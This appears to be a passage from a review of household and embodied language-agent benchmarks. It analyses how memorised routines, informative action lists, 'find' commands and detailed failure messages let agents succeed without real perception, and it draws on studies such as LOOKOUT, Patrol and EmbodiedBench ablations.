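Every model failed almost completely when given two examples of the wrong type, even though it still received a full description of whatever it found. The models did about as well as usual with one example of each type, so they could evidently pick out the relevant example but couldn't adapt an irrelevant one.

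Part of this collapse may have occurred simply because some agents didn't know the right command. The standard prompt relies on its examples to show how commands are worded, and the team paired "put" tasks with "examine" examples, in which the agent never needs to put anything down.

Two further tests make it unlikely that this was the full explanation. In one, GPT-3.5-Instruct saw examples of putting one object somewhere and then had to do the same with two objects, which takes no new commands. Its success rate was 9%, compared with 52% when the examples matched the task. In the other, it saw examples of heating an object and putting it somewhere, and then had to put an object somewhere without heating it. Its success rate fell from 18% to zero. The 134 games are spread over six types, so each figure comes from only a couple of dozen games, but the drops are very large.

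The reasoning written into the examples mattered less than the sequence of actions, at least for the GPT models. When Verma and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a generic phrase of encouragement, the scores of the two GPT-3.5 models changed by less than four points and GPT-4's improved, but Claude 3 Opus lost more than twenty points. The team concluded that the models mostly retrieve and imitate a similar solution from the prompt. The later journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added a shopping task and more models, including GPT-4o, and reached the same conclusion.

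The best models of 2026 no longer need worked examples in the prompt to do well in ALFWorld. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Sol completed 94.7% of 150 games. The paper's description of the prompt mentions the task, the history, the current observation and the permitted actions, but no worked examples. In 2024, taking examples out of a prompt would have removed a major source of household routines, but a current model can produce those routines without examples.

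### When the instruction is missing or wrong

If a routine determines most of the steps, an agent shouldn't need the full instruction. Liu and colleagues shortened ALFWorld's instructions to a few keywords, so that "put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf", and tested whether agents still achieved the original goal. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 94.0% of games, one game fewer than with the full instruction. When it could also ask for clarification, it never did, and it succeeded in 90.0%. The small open model Qwen3-8B fell from 72.0% with the full instruction to 47.3% with keywords when it couldn't ask.

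This is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds, because the keywords usually kept the object, the destination and any required state, such as "clean". Only the verb and the grammar were missing, and it is easy to guess from "kettle" and "shelf" that the kettle goes on the shelf. The same study also tested ScienceWorld, a text game about school science, after removing facts that an agent can't guess, such as which box to use for which result. GPT-5.6-Sol's score fell from 84.0% to 35.3% when it couldn't ask questions. Household instructions can be cut so heavily because a model can infer most of their content from the usual household routines.

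In another experiment, Liu and colleagues stopped games partway through and replaced the task with "xxxx". The agents could still read the history, the current description and the permitted actions, and they could ask what the task was. GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 81.3% of its responses. When the next step was apparent, as when the agent had picked up a phone and was standing at a closed safe, it acted 99.7% of the time. When the object or destination was still undetermined, it acted in only 28.9% of responses and otherwise asked. With no way of knowing the original goal, the model continued the sequence already under way.

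Training on solved games strengthens this habit. The team gave seven open models a new task in the middle of a game, chosen so that the next action in the original recording was now wrong. The models chose that action in 1% to 6% of their responses before training on ALFWorld, and in 14% to 55% after 800 training steps. One trained model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding into a drawer.

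As training went on, the models also paid less attention to the task instructions and more to the current observation, which they received as text. They learned to continue a familiar sequence from the cues in that observation, with less regard for what the user had asked.

### Three things called memorization

When people say a model has "memorized" a household benchmark, they may mean that it has general household knowledge, that it learned routines from the benchmark's training set, or that the test tasks appeared in its pretraining data, the huge collection of text it was first trained on. General household knowledge would also help a real robot, but a routine that works only in one simulator would not. Recalling a test answer is not evidence of ability.

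General household knowledge is hard to isolate because most experiments also give the model other information. The 40% success rate on EB-ALFRED without worked examples and GPT-5.6-Sol's 94.7% in ALFWorld both suggest that models have already learned many household routines. But the agents in those experiments also had images or descriptions of the scene, and their pretraining could have included ALFRED tasks.

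The evidence for routines learned from the training set is much more direct. Choi and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 1 on ALFRED's training tasks. Its success rate rose from 13.66% to 60.08%, even though it still planned without images, scene descriptions or feedback and no longer had any worked examples. On WAH-NL, a planner trained on ALFRED scored 10.38%, compared with 32.22% before that training. WAH-NL words some commands differently ("grab" for "pick up", for example), which may explain part of the drop. Still, a planner that had mainly learned how homes work should not have become so much worse at chores in another simulated home.

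GPT-2's mistakes also support this. Jansen noticed that his model tended to put used cutlery in the fridge or the microwave, and traced this to ALFRED's demonstrations, which often leave cutlery in odd places. The tendency is very unlikely to have come from general knowledge of kitchens.

Testing an agent in new rooms doesn't reveal such routines. LLaMA 2 13B, planning without observations, completed 17.82% of ALFRED tasks in familiar rooms and 17.70% in new ones. The new rooms look different but contain the same types of task, and a room's appearance can't affect a planner that never sees it. *Understanding Natural Language in Context* (2022), another study that plans ALFRED tasks from language alone, notes that its training and test data may contain duplicates because separate tasks can become identical when the images are removed.

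There is only circumstantial evidence that GPT-4o saw the test tasks during pretraining. Yang and colleagues took the EB-ALFRED tasks from ALFRED's validation set, which was already several years old when they tested GPT-4o, so the model's pretraining data could have included them. They also edited many of the instructions and had GPT-4o rewrite those in the common-sense and complex-instruction groups. Without images, GPT-4o did at least as well on the rewritten tasks as on the base tasks, so it probably didn't depend on recognizing the original wording. It could still have memorized the plans, which the rewriting left largely unchanged.

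Exposure to test data could also teach an agent the layout of a particular test room, which household routines can't reveal. If a text-only agent repeatedly went straight to the right closed cabinet for a cup, and neither its action list nor its feedback revealed the cup's location, remembered test data would be a plausible explanation.

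## Skills and action lists that reveal the scene

An agent that knows a household routine still needs to know where the apple is in a particular kitchen. It may be able to get the location from its interface, meaning the commands it can give and the lists of actions or objects it receives. Some commands search for objects automatically, and some lists reveal which objects are within reach.

### The "find" command in EB-ALFRED

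Yang and colleagues describe a successful EB-ALFRED attempt in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to slice a tomato, heat it in the microwave and put it in the sink. After one invalid action, the model wrote a 20-action plan from a single image, and the plan completed the task. When describing the image, the model mentioned white cabinets, a stove, two copper-colored pots and a microwave, but no tomato, knife or sink.

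Seven of the 20 actions were "find" commands, such as "find a Knife" and "find a Tomato". According to the prompt, "find" is always valid if the object is in the scene. The command takes the agent to the object wherever it is, so Claude could plan the whole task without knowing where anything was.

EB-ALFRED inherited this command from LoTa-Bench. Choi and colleagues assumed that the agent already knows where every object is, and noted that a real robot could learn this by exploring the home and building a map. They also considered travel to a named object a well-studied ability to expect of a home robot. This simplification is reasonable for testing planning from language, but not for testing visual ability.

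Agents with images can also choose several actions from a single image. GPT-4o averaged 16.3 actions and 4.4 plans per EB-ALFRED task, so it planned from a new image only about once every four actions.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests how much searching the command saves. They tested RoboAgent after successive stages of training on EB-ALFRED and on the rendered version of ALFWorld, where an agent can travel only to receptacles. One stage, which used corrected versions of the agent's own attempts, raised success on ALFWorld from 44.8% to 73.1%, but on EB-ALFRED only from 62.0% to 64.3%. Xu and colleagues attribute RoboAgent's lead over other agents on ALFWorld mainly to better exploration. Exploration matters much less on EB-ALFRED, where the agent can simply ask for an object. The training also improved other abilities, so the 28-point gain does not measure search alone.

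However, "find" doesn't open doors. If the tomato is in a closed fridge, the agent may notice the closed door in the image, or it may try to pick up the tomato and fail.

### Object names in the action list

EB-ALFRED's list has 171 to 298 actions, but the first 162 name the same objects in every scene, so the list reveals less about the scene than its length suggests. Yang and colleagues' example list includes a bathtub, a bed, a fridge and a toilet, which are unlikely to all be in one room. An agent therefore can't conclude from the entry "find a Tomato" that the room contains a tomato.

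The other 9 to 136 entries depend on the scene. They distinguish objects of the same kind by number, as in "Apple_2" or "Cabinet_10". In the example list, nine additional cabinets account for 27 entries, because the agent can find, open or close each one. These entries reveal the number of cabinets but not their locations or contents.

Combined with "find", a number is enough to locate an object. If a task requires two books, the agent can ask for "Book_2" and doesn't have to recognize which book it has already moved.

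The list also limits what a description can refer to. One of EB-ALFRED's worked examples asks the agent to examine a credit card "by the light of a tall lamp". The list has only two kinds of lamp, DeskLamp and FloorLamp, so an agent can guess which one is tall without seeing either. This may partly explain why GPT-4o didn't do worse on the appearance tasks without images. But the list includes several kinds of table and no colors, so an agent without images would have to guess which one is "the black table in the corner".

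### Searching by trial in EB-Habitat

The 70 actions in EB-Habitat cover 16 places to go, 33 kinds of object to pick up, 11 places to put them, and five commands each for opening and closing. No action locates an object such as a lemon, so the agent has to search the furniture.

A text-only agent can find a lemon by trying to pick it up at each stop, since the command works only if the lemon is close. If the lemon is in one of the 11 places where the agent can put things down, the agent makes ten invalid attempts in the worst case, which is exactly as many as the benchmark allows. The whole task, including the delivery, then takes about 25 actions, and the limit is 30. Blind search is therefore just feasible for one object, but an agent looking for three objects is still allowed only ten failures in total.

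Agents that receive images sometimes search this way too. In one task that it completed successfully, the open model InternVL2.5-78B had to move a spoon, a sponge and a bottle of cleanser. It planned to pick up the sponge from the TV stand although it hadn't seen a sponge there, and the pickup failed. It later made the same mistake with the cleanser.

Xu and colleagues deliberately gave RoboAgent a similar strategy on EB-Habitat. RoboAgent normally checks the image to see whether it has found an object. Because EB-Habitat looks quite different from RoboAgent's training scenes, the team replaced this check with a lookup in the action list. If the list includes the object's name, RoboAgent treats the object as found and tries to grasp it, even if the object isn't visible. The team also removed the images from the parts of RoboAgent that describe the scene and judge the outcomes of actions,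 so the agent used images only to look for objects whose names weren't on the list.

With these changes, RoboAgent completed 22.3% of the tasks, far fewer than GPT-4o's 59.0%, so the lookup clearly could not replace a capable agent. But a reader who saw only the score might assume that RoboAgent had relied on images throughout.

The worked examples for EB-Habitat also contain visual facts. The reasoning in one example identifies table 1 as the black table, and in InternVL's attempt, the brown table is table 2. If the tables have the same numbers and colors in every scene, an agent can learn the colors from the prompt.

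### Coordinates in EB-Manipulation

The EB-Manipulation prompt gives each object's position as three whole numbers from 0 to 100, such as [45, 13, 18] for "object 1". The agent therefore only has to identify the object, not judge its distance. The 2025 version of the paper by Yang and colleagues lists these positions among the agent's inputs, alongside the boxes that mark objects in the image.

Yang and colleagues don't say whether the object positions stayed in the prompt when they removed the images. The positions are part of the text, and the results strongly suggest that they stayed. Without images, GPT-4o still completed 37 of the 228 tasks. If the positions had also been missing, it would have had to guess where each object was on the table and would almost never have grasped anything.

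An agent that is given the objects' positions has a fair chance of succeeding by guessing. If there are four objects on the table, there are 12 ways to choose one to pick up and another to put it on or in. In the benchmark's examples, moving an object takes about five actions, so the limit of 15 allows three tries. Three different guesses out of 12 would succeed 25% of the time. With six objects there are 30 combinations, and the chance falls to 10%. GPT-4o's 16.2% lies between these figures. This crude estimate assumes that every grasp works and that a wrong move doesn't spoil the next try, but it shows that the agent could have earned such a score without identifying any of the objects.

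Some positions also reveal what an object is. In one worked example, the shape sorter has a height of 37, while the three other objects have a height of 17. In another, the sponge has a height of 19, and the two areas it might have to wipe have a height of 15. An agent that has seen these examples can recognize the sorter or the sponge from its height alone, which leaves fewer objects to guess between.

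### A search script that solves ALFWorld

ALFWorld's text game has no "find" command and no coordinates, so the agent has to search by reading the description of one receptacle after another. Chen and Chen investigated how much of this text an agent needs. They use "perception" to mean reading these descriptions.

They wrote a script called Patrol, which uses no language model and works as follows:

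1. Before the game, count how often each kind of object lies in each kind of receptacle in the training games.
2. Rank the receptacles in the room by how often they held the kind of object the task requires.
3. Go to the next receptacle in the ranking and open it if it is closed.
4. Check whether the object is there. If it isn't, go back to step 3.
5. Take the object and carry out a fixed routine for the type of task, such as cleaning it and then putting it in its destination.

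For the task "clean some bowl and put it in cabinet", Patrol goes to cabinets 6, 5 and 4 in that order. It finds a bowl in cabinet 4, takes it, cleans it and puts it away. The game takes ten steps.

Patrol solved all 134 games in new rooms, averaging 9.7 steps per game, and 138 of the 140 games in familiar rooms. The expert program that comes with ALFWorld solved 90.3% of the games in new rooms and 83.6% in familiar ones, even though it has facts about the room that agents don't receive.

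Both of Patrol's failures came from its rigid search. In one game, the ladle was on the dining table, its destination, but Patrol had ranked the table behind 27 cabinets and ran out of steps before reaching it. In the other, the missing CDs were on a desk that shared its location with a drawer. When Patrol tried to go from the drawer to the desk, the game returned "Nothing happens.", so the script never checked the desk.

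Patrol needs slightly more information than the one fact per stop that Chen and Chen say it reads, because it must also know which receptacles are in the room and which are closed. But it never has to interpret the rest of the description or change its plan when something unexpected happens. Success in ALFWorld therefore shows little more than that an agent can recognize an object's name and follow a sensible search order.

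The search order works because ALFWorld places objects in similar locations across rooms. Patrol gets these locations from the training games, while a language model could get some of them from general household knowledge. The same script would do worse in a benchmark where object locations vary more between rooms.

### How the list of permitted actions reveals the object

Patrol needs only one fact from the description, whether the object it is looking for is at its current location, and it can get that from ALFWorld's optional list of permitted actions instead. The list includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only when the agent is at cabinet 4 and the bowl is there to take.

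Chen and Chen tested a second version of Patrol that ignored the descriptions and read only the list. It also solved all 134 games in new rooms and 97.1% in familiar ones. They then added decoys to the list, so that it included an action for taking the object at every receptacle. The list-only version's success in new rooms fell to 18.7%, while the version that read the descriptions still solved every game.

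ALFWorld's action list reveals which objects are nearby because the game updates it to match the true state of the room. EB-ALFRED's list doesn't reveal this, because it includes "pick up the Apple" throughout the task, whether or not an apple is nearby.

The leak affects only agents that receive the list. A multimodal agent that received it could find the bowl without looking at the image. Ordinary feedback can have a similar effect. According to Xu and colleagues, some earlier studies of the rendered version of ALFWorld gave agents a text response to each action, which could list newly visible objects.

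There was already evidence from text games that agents with a list of valid actions may not need to understand the descriptions. Chen and Chen cite *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (2021), in which Shunyu Yao, Karthik Narasimhan and Matthew Hausknecht replaced the descriptions with hashes, codes that preserve none of the meaning. Their agent, which was not based on a large language model, performed just as well with the hashes as with the original text. Hashing is milder than removing the descriptions, since an agent can still recognize a hash it has seen before.

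### How LOOKOUT tests which text an agent uses

An agent that receives both the description and the list could be relying on either. Chen and Chen's evaluation protocol, LOOKOUT, separates their effects by changing one at a time.

One part of LOOKOUT uses single moments from games that the expert solved. The researchers edit the input so that the correct next action changes, and then check whether the agent's choice changes with it. They make four kinds of edit:

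- They add the object the agent is looking for to a receptacle that doesn't contain it.
- They remove the object from a receptacle where the agent should take it.
- They replace the confirmation of a successful action with "Nothing happens."
- They show a closed receptacle as open and empty.

They apply each edit to the description alone, to the list alone, or to both. The agent's *responsiveness* to an edit e is

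Rₑ = σₑ [π(Aₑ | xᵉ) − π(Aₑ | x)].

Here x is the original input, xᵉ is the edited input, and Aₑ is the action whose probability the edit should change. The policy π gives the probability that the agent chooses this action. The sign σₑ is +1 if the edit should raise the probability and −1 if it should lower it. A responsiveness of 1 means the agent fully follows the edit, and 0 means the agent ignores the edit.

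Suppose an agent takes a bowl from a cabinet in all eight answers to the original input. After the researchers delete the bowl from the text, the agent still tries to take it in two of eight answers. The probability of taking the bowl has fallen from 1 to 0.25, as it should, so the responsiveness is 0.75. Chen and Chen collected eight answers for each of 6,494 inputs, which they built from 1,376 moments in the games.

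The other part of LOOKOUT runs whole games under altered conditions:

- In the *blind* test, every description in the prompt is empty, including those from earlier steps, but the list is accurate.
- In the *decoy* test, the list offers to let the agent take the object at every receptacle.
- In the *slip* test, each action that handles an object has a 30% chance of failing. The room stays the same and the game answers "Nothing happens."
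- In the *hint* test, the task includes the name of a receptacle where the object is, or of one where it isn't.

### Results for trained agents

Chen and Chen tested the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model. They also tested four agents that other groups had trained from these models on ALFWorld with the reinforcement learning methods PPO, GRPO and GiGPO, in which an agent learns from rewards for success. The table gives percentage success rates in new rooms.

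| Agent | Normal | Blind | Decoy | Blind and decoy | Slip | True hint | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO-1.5B | 50.7 | 25.4 | 42.5 | 9.7 | 41.8 | 73.9 | 34.3 |
| GRPO-1.5B | 60.5 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 6.7 | 52.2 | 77.6 | 38.8 |
| GiGPO-1.5B | 79.1 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 25.4 | 67.2 | 91.8 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.7 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 36.6 | 3.0 |
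| GiGPO-7B | 91.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 99.3 | 64.9 |

GiGPO-7B, the strongest agent, solved 123 of the 134 games under normal conditions, 100 without descriptions and 112 with decoys in the action list. With both changes, it solved only 32. Either source of information was therefore enough for most of its success, even when the other was missing or unreliable.

Even the 32 games don't show what the agent can do without information about the room. The decoys affect only the actions for taking the object. The rest of the list is still accurate, so it reveals the names of the places the agent can go and whether the agent can clean or put down what it is supposed to be holding.

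The decoys lower GiGPO-7B's score by 8.2 points, just outside the 95% margin of error of 7.8 points, calculated as for EmbodiedBench. The blind test lowers it by 17.2 points, well outside its margin of 8.7. Results in familiar rooms follow the same pattern, with 97.1% under normal conditions, 78.6% in the blind test, 89.3% with decoys and 35.0% with both.

Agents with high success rates didn't all use the text in the same way. GRPO-1.5B did better than PPO-1.5B under normal conditions but worse in the blind test, where it kept less than a third of its success. The responsiveness scores, averaged over the four kinds of edit, also differ:

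| Agent | Description edited | List edited | Both edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| GRPO-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| GiGPO-1.5B | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| GiGPO-7B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

GiGPO-7B responded more to the description, and GiGPO-1.5B more to the list. Neither model simply reacted to any change in its input. Chen and Chen also tested GiGPO-7B with unrelated objects added or the objects reordered, and its choices varied about as much as when it received the same input again.

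Editing only the description or only the action list makes the two contradict each other. If the description includes a bowl but the list has no action for taking it, an agent trained to choose from the list probably won't try. The scores for single edits therefore show which source an agent relies on when the two conflict, but it may still use both when they agree.

### Failed actions and false hints

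The slip test measures whether agents notice when an action fails. The usual version of Patrol doesn't check, so every action that handles an object has to work the first time. Each has a 70% chance of working, so the chance that three all work is 0.7³, or about 34%, which is close to Patrol's 33.6% success rate in new rooms. When Chen and Chen changed the script to repeat any action that returned "Nothing happens.", it again solved every game, with fewer than two extra steps on average.

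Few of the trained agents had learned this simple rule. GiGPO-7B immediately repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. When the researchers edited both the feedback and the list to show that a successful action had failed, GiGPO-7B's responsiveness was 0.03. Only GRPO-1.5B responded notably to this edit, with a responsiveness of 0.30.

GiGPO-7B nevertheless solved 87.3% of the games in the slip test, which is within the margin of error of its normal score. It usually detected the failure later, when the next action in the task wasn't permitted. If it had failed to pick up the bowl, for example, it couldn't clean it. This delay added an average of 7.4 steps per game. ALFWorld allows 50 steps, so the agent usually had time to recover after ignoring the feedback at first.

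The hints reveal a different weakness. With a false hint, GiGPO-7B went to the named receptacle first in every game. This was reasonable, since a person who gives directions usually means to help. But a wasted trip takes only a step or two, and the agent's success rate fell from 91.8% to 64.9%, so it must often have failed to resume a proper search when the object wasn't there.

### What happens without the list

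When Chen and Chen removed the action list, no agent solved a single game. GiGPO-7B, for instance, wrote "go to coffee table 1", but the game accepts only "coffeetable 1". The list supplies both the exact names of the actions and information about the room, and these failures don't show which of the two the agents were missing. Chen and Chen therefore didn't use the test to measure perception.

All six models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and each trained agent learned the games with the list in its prompt. Agents that learned without the list, or by imitating solved games, might use the descriptions differently. Chen and Chen also ran each whole-game test only once per game.

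The agents had also probably never encountered decoys or random failures during training. An agent that does badly under these conditions may be unable to use the information, or it may never have needed to check whether the list was accurate or an action had worked. Chen and Chen propose training an agent on altered games to distinguish these explanations. Patrol's results don't depend on how the agents were trained, and they already show that the standard games can be solved from the list alone.

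## What failure messages say and how they replace looking

An agent can also learn about a room from failed actions. Many benchmarks return a text message when an action fails, and a message that gives the reason may contain a fact that the agent would otherwise have had to see. How well this substitutes for looking depends on how much of the scene the message describes and how heavily the benchmark penalizes failed actions.

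### Four levels of feedback

Feedback on a failed action comes at four levels of detail:

- **No feedback.** The agent isn't told whether the action worked. LoTa-Bench's basic planner works this way.
- **A success/failure signal.** The agent learns that the action failed, but not why.
- **The reason.** The agent also learns what prevented the action, for example that its hand was full.
- **The remedy.** The agent learns what to do next, for example to open the fridge first.

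The table gives the wording of some real messages. The last column shows how else an agent could have learned the same fact.

| Benchmark | Wording | Level | Other ways to learn the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld text game | "Nothing happens" | Signal | Checking whether the next action is possible |
| LoTa-Bench | "put down failed" | Signal | Seeing the object still in the hand |
| LoTa-Bench | "Robot is not holding any object" | Reason | An image, or the agent's own history |
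| LoTa-Bench | "Apple is not visible because it is in fridge" | Reason, and in effect the remedy | Opening the fridge |
| EB-ALFRED | "another object is already being held" | Reason | An image, or the agent's own history |
| EB-Navigation | "a StandardIslandHeight is blocking you from moving forward" | Reason | An image |

None of these messages is an instruction, but the one about the apple comes close, because an agent that knows the apple is in the fridge can easily infer that it should open the fridge.

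ALFWorld's text game gives the same reply to a misspelled command, a wrong object name and an action that changes nothing. Shridhar and colleagues write that this reply contains no useful feedback, so an agent that always picks its most likely command tends to repeat the mistake. Their agent, BUTLER, avoided this by generating alternative commands after a failure. The objection that detailed failure messages replace sight applies to LoTa-Bench, EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat, but not to ALFWorld's text game, where the scene descriptions provide the information.

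Yang and colleagues describe the feedback in EB-Habitat as similar to EB-ALFRED's. After a failed pickup, InternVL2.5-78B wrote that the sponge "was not near the robot", presumably repeating the feedback message. This explains the failure but rules out only one location, so the agent still has to search the others.

The feedback in EB-Navigation is more detailed than Yang and colleagues describe. They say the agent receives only a valid/invalid signal, which a real robot could also obtain. But the message about the kitchen island comes from a worked example in their prompt, and GPT-4o's recorded attempts also mention being blocked by a baseboard and a countertop. If the agents did receive such reasons, a lack of them can't explain why GPT-4o did so badly there without images. The name of an obstacle doesn't reveal where the target is, but it can be a clue. In one attempt to reach a pot, GPT-4o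 reasoned that being blocked by the countertop "indicates proximity to the target".

### From a failed action to the next one

Choi and colleagues wrote their messages using the simulator's error messages and its record of the room. A worked example in their prompt shows how a planner without images can use one. The task is to rinse an apple and put it on the table:

1. The planner asks to find an apple and pick it up.
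2. The pickup fails, and the message gives the apple's location as the fridge.
3. The planner finds the fridge and opens it.
4. It finds the apple again, picks it up and continues with the usual routine for rinsing.

The planner started with the default plan, and the failure message supplied the one fact that made this kitchen different. The planner therefore never had to detect that the fridge was closed or infer where the apple might be. The example also shows the model how to respond to such a message, so the model doesn't have to work out the remedy.

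EB-ALFRED's prompt gives similar help in general terms, with instructions to reflect on why an action was invalid and adjust the plan. The agent's output must also include an explanation of the last failure.

The prompt also lists the conditions for each action, so an agent can sometimes infer why an action failed even if the benchmark removes the reason from its failure message. An agent can pick up an object only if it is close to the object, its hand is empty and the object isn't inside a closed receptacle. If a pickup fails right after "find an Apple", and the agent knows from its history that its hand is empty, the apple is probably in a closed receptacle. The agent still doesn't know which one to open, but for an apple the fridge is a good guess.

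### Ten closed containers

A simple example shows how much a detailed message can be worth. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of ten closed containers. An agent that opens them in turn needs between one and ten attempts, with an average of

(1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5.

If a failed pickup produces a message that names the container, the agent can open the right one after a single failed attempt. When the object is equally likely to be in any of ten containers, that message conveys log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. Opening the first container conveys only 0.47 bits on average, because the object probably isn't there, and no signal with two possible outcomes can convey more than one bit on average.

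Household knowledge makes the message less valuable. If the object is in the fridge 70% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other nine containers, an agent that starts with the fridge needs 2.5 attempts on average. The message then carries about 1.8 bits of information.

A camera can't see through a closed door, so even an agent with images has to open containers to see whether the object is inside. A failure message that names the object's container can therefore be more useful than an image, because it reveals the object's location while the container is still closed.

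How much searching by trial hurts an agent depends on the step limit. Suppose an agent has 30 steps, as in EB-ALFRED, but no "find" command that leads to the object. It needs one action to reach a container and another to open it. Without images, it also has to attempt a pickup to discover whether the object is inside. Once it has the object, delivery takes two more actions, and heating the object first takes another ten. The table compares three agents, with the object again equally likely to be in any of the ten containers.

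| What the agent receives | Actions if the object is in the kth container it opens | Success, delivery only | Success, heating and delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success/failure signal, no images | 3k + 2 | 90% | 60% |
| Success/failure signal and images | 2k + 3 | 100% | 80% |
| Message naming the container, no images | 6 | 100% | 100% |

The formulas cover only delivery. The third agent needs six actions wherever the object is. Its first pickup fails, then it takes three actions to reach the container, open it and take the object, and two more to deliver it. If the object must also be heated, the agent needs 16 actions, still far below the limit. On the longer task, it does better than the agent with images.

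A strict cap on invalid actions limits blind guessing but does little about messages that reveal the answer after a single failure. EmbodiedBench's cap of ten wouldn't stop the first agent in the table, which makes at most nine invalid attempts. With a cap of three, that agent could check no more than four containers, and its success rate would fall to 40% on both tasks. The agent that receives the container's name would be unaffected, because it makes only one invalid attempt. That attempt doesn't lower its success rate either, as long as it finishes the task.

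### Replanning in LoTa-Bench

Choi and colleagues tested whether such messages help a planner that receives no images. They ran two sizes of LLaMA 2 on 208 ALFRED tasks. In the replanning version, the prompt included a message after every failed step and three extra worked examples of recovering from failure.

| Model | Without messages | With messages and extra examples | Change (points) | 95% margin (points) |
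|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 44 of 208 (21.2%) | 37 of 208 (17.8%) | −3.4 | ±7.6 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 45 of 208 (21.6%) | 50 of 208 (24.0%) | +2.4 | ±8.1 |

The team concluded that replanning helps the larger model and suggested that the smaller one may be unable to learn it from a few examples. That is plausible, but both changes are well within their margins of error (calculated as for the image ablation), so replanning may have had no effect on either model.

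Besides changing the feedback, the experiment added three examples, which could have helped or distracted the models regardless of the messages. Choi and colleagues tried to limit this effect by basing all three examples on the rinsed-apple task, which was already in the prompt.

The effect may be small partly because many mistakes don't produce a failure message. If a planner picks up the wrong object, the pickup still works. Most of GPT-3's failures on these tasks were wrong choices of object or action, and only about a fifth were kinds that failure messages can correct, such as reaching into a closed drawer. Even perfect use of the messages would have left most failures uncorrected for a planner like GPT-3, though LLaMA 2 may have failed for different reasons.

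Some messages also correct mistakes unrelated to sight. In one successful example, LLaMA 2 70B tried to put down a tissue box it had never picked up, then recovered after receiving a message that its hand was empty. It could have avoided this error by keeping track of its own actions.

### Removing feedback from EB-ALFRED

Yang and colleagues did the reverse experiment, taking feedback away from agents that normally receive it. They used the 50 base tasks in EB-ALFRED and kept the images. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 64% to 54%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 72% to 64%.

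These drops amount to five tasks for GPT-4o and four for Claude. The margins of error are about 19 and 18 points, so neither result is reliable alone. With both models combined, the loss is 9 tasks out of 100, with a margin of about 13 points. Both models did worse, which makes a real effect more likely, but its size is very uncertain.

On the same 50 tasks, GPT-4o completed only one fewer without images. Yang and colleagues infer from their experiments on feedback and worked examples that high-level tasks depend more on text than on images. The results point in that direction, but in the feedback experiment GPT-4o completed five fewer tasks without feedback and one fewer without images, and that difference alone is too small to settle the matter.

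Removing the feedback took away both the success/failure signal and the reason for any failure, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of detailed messages. The agents might have recovered most of the lost performance with the signal alone. They may also have had some indication of failure without feedback, since EmbodiedBench normally asks the agent for a new plan after an invalid action.

Agents also don't always use the feedback they receive. In the analysis of GPT-4o's failed attempts on EB-ALFRED, 17% of the errors were *reflection errors*, in which the model didn't recognize an earlier mistake or adapt its plan to the feedback. Other mistakes produced no message. In one failed attempt, GPT-4o should have looked for a second book but kept handling the first. Repeating valid actions on the wrong book doesn't trigger a failure message, so the agent would have had to notice the problem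 from the images or its own history.

### Blocked moves in VisGym

The clearest evidence that multimodal agents rely on failure messages comes from outside household tasks. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 17 environments in which models must act on images over many steps, including puzzles, mazes and robot-arm tasks. After every action, the agent receives a new image and a line of text about the result, such as "Cannot move into a wall."

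The team removed this text in four environments: a maze viewed from above, a maze viewed from inside, a sliding-block puzzle and a puzzle about correcting a matchstick equation. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models, Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.5V. All four models' average success fell, though they still received an image after every move.

In principle, an agent in the maze viewed from above doesn't need the message. It can see the walls before it moves, and if its marker stays in the same place afterwards, the move must have failed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to judge from images whether an action was valid. Another of their experiments supports this for GPT-5, which often succeeded three to four times as frequently when text characters replaced the images. The matchstick puzzle was an exception. All the models did better on it with images, probably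 because the text version distorted the shapes of the symbols.

The removed text also included error messages about incorrectly formatted commands, so the drop in performance can't be attributed only to losing messages about blocked moves. Removing the feedback also changed the models' behavior in ways that have little to do with perception. They gave up less often, apparently because repeated messages about invalid moves had led them to abandon tasks. They also repeated ineffective actions less often, according to labels assigned by another model, GPT-4.1. Wang and colleagues found this surprising, since overall performance was worse.

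A message doesn't help if the agent forgets it. In one maze, Claude Sonnet 4 tried to move left into a wall and got a message saying it couldn't. Nine observations later, it was back in the same place and tried the same move again.

These results suggest that failure messages can compensate for weak vision even when the images contain all the necessary information. They don't show how large the effect would be in a household task, where an agent can often continue with a familiar routine and some relevant facts are hidden behind closed doors.

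### Agents designed around feedback

Learning from failure is central to the design of some household agents. *Grounding LLMs For Robot Task Planning Using Closed-loop State Feedback* (Bhat, Kaypak and colleagues, 2024) tests one such agent, BrainBody-LLM, in the household simulator VirtualHome. The agent uses one language model to plan and another to turn each step into a command. If a command fails, the planner receives the simulator's error message, which identifies the action and the reason it failed, and writes a new plan from that point. The planner's prompt contains examples that pair an error message with an explanation and a corrected plan. As in LoTa-Bench, the examples teach the model how to use the reason for a failure to correct the plan.

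The agent has no visual perception, and Bhat and colleagues assume that it already knows where the objects are. With GPT-4, they report a 29% improvement in success over earlier methods. The comparison covers the whole design, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the error messages. The agent can also replan only a limited number of times, after which it skips any step that fails. Probing therefore uses up a limited allowance, much as it does under a cap on invalid actions.

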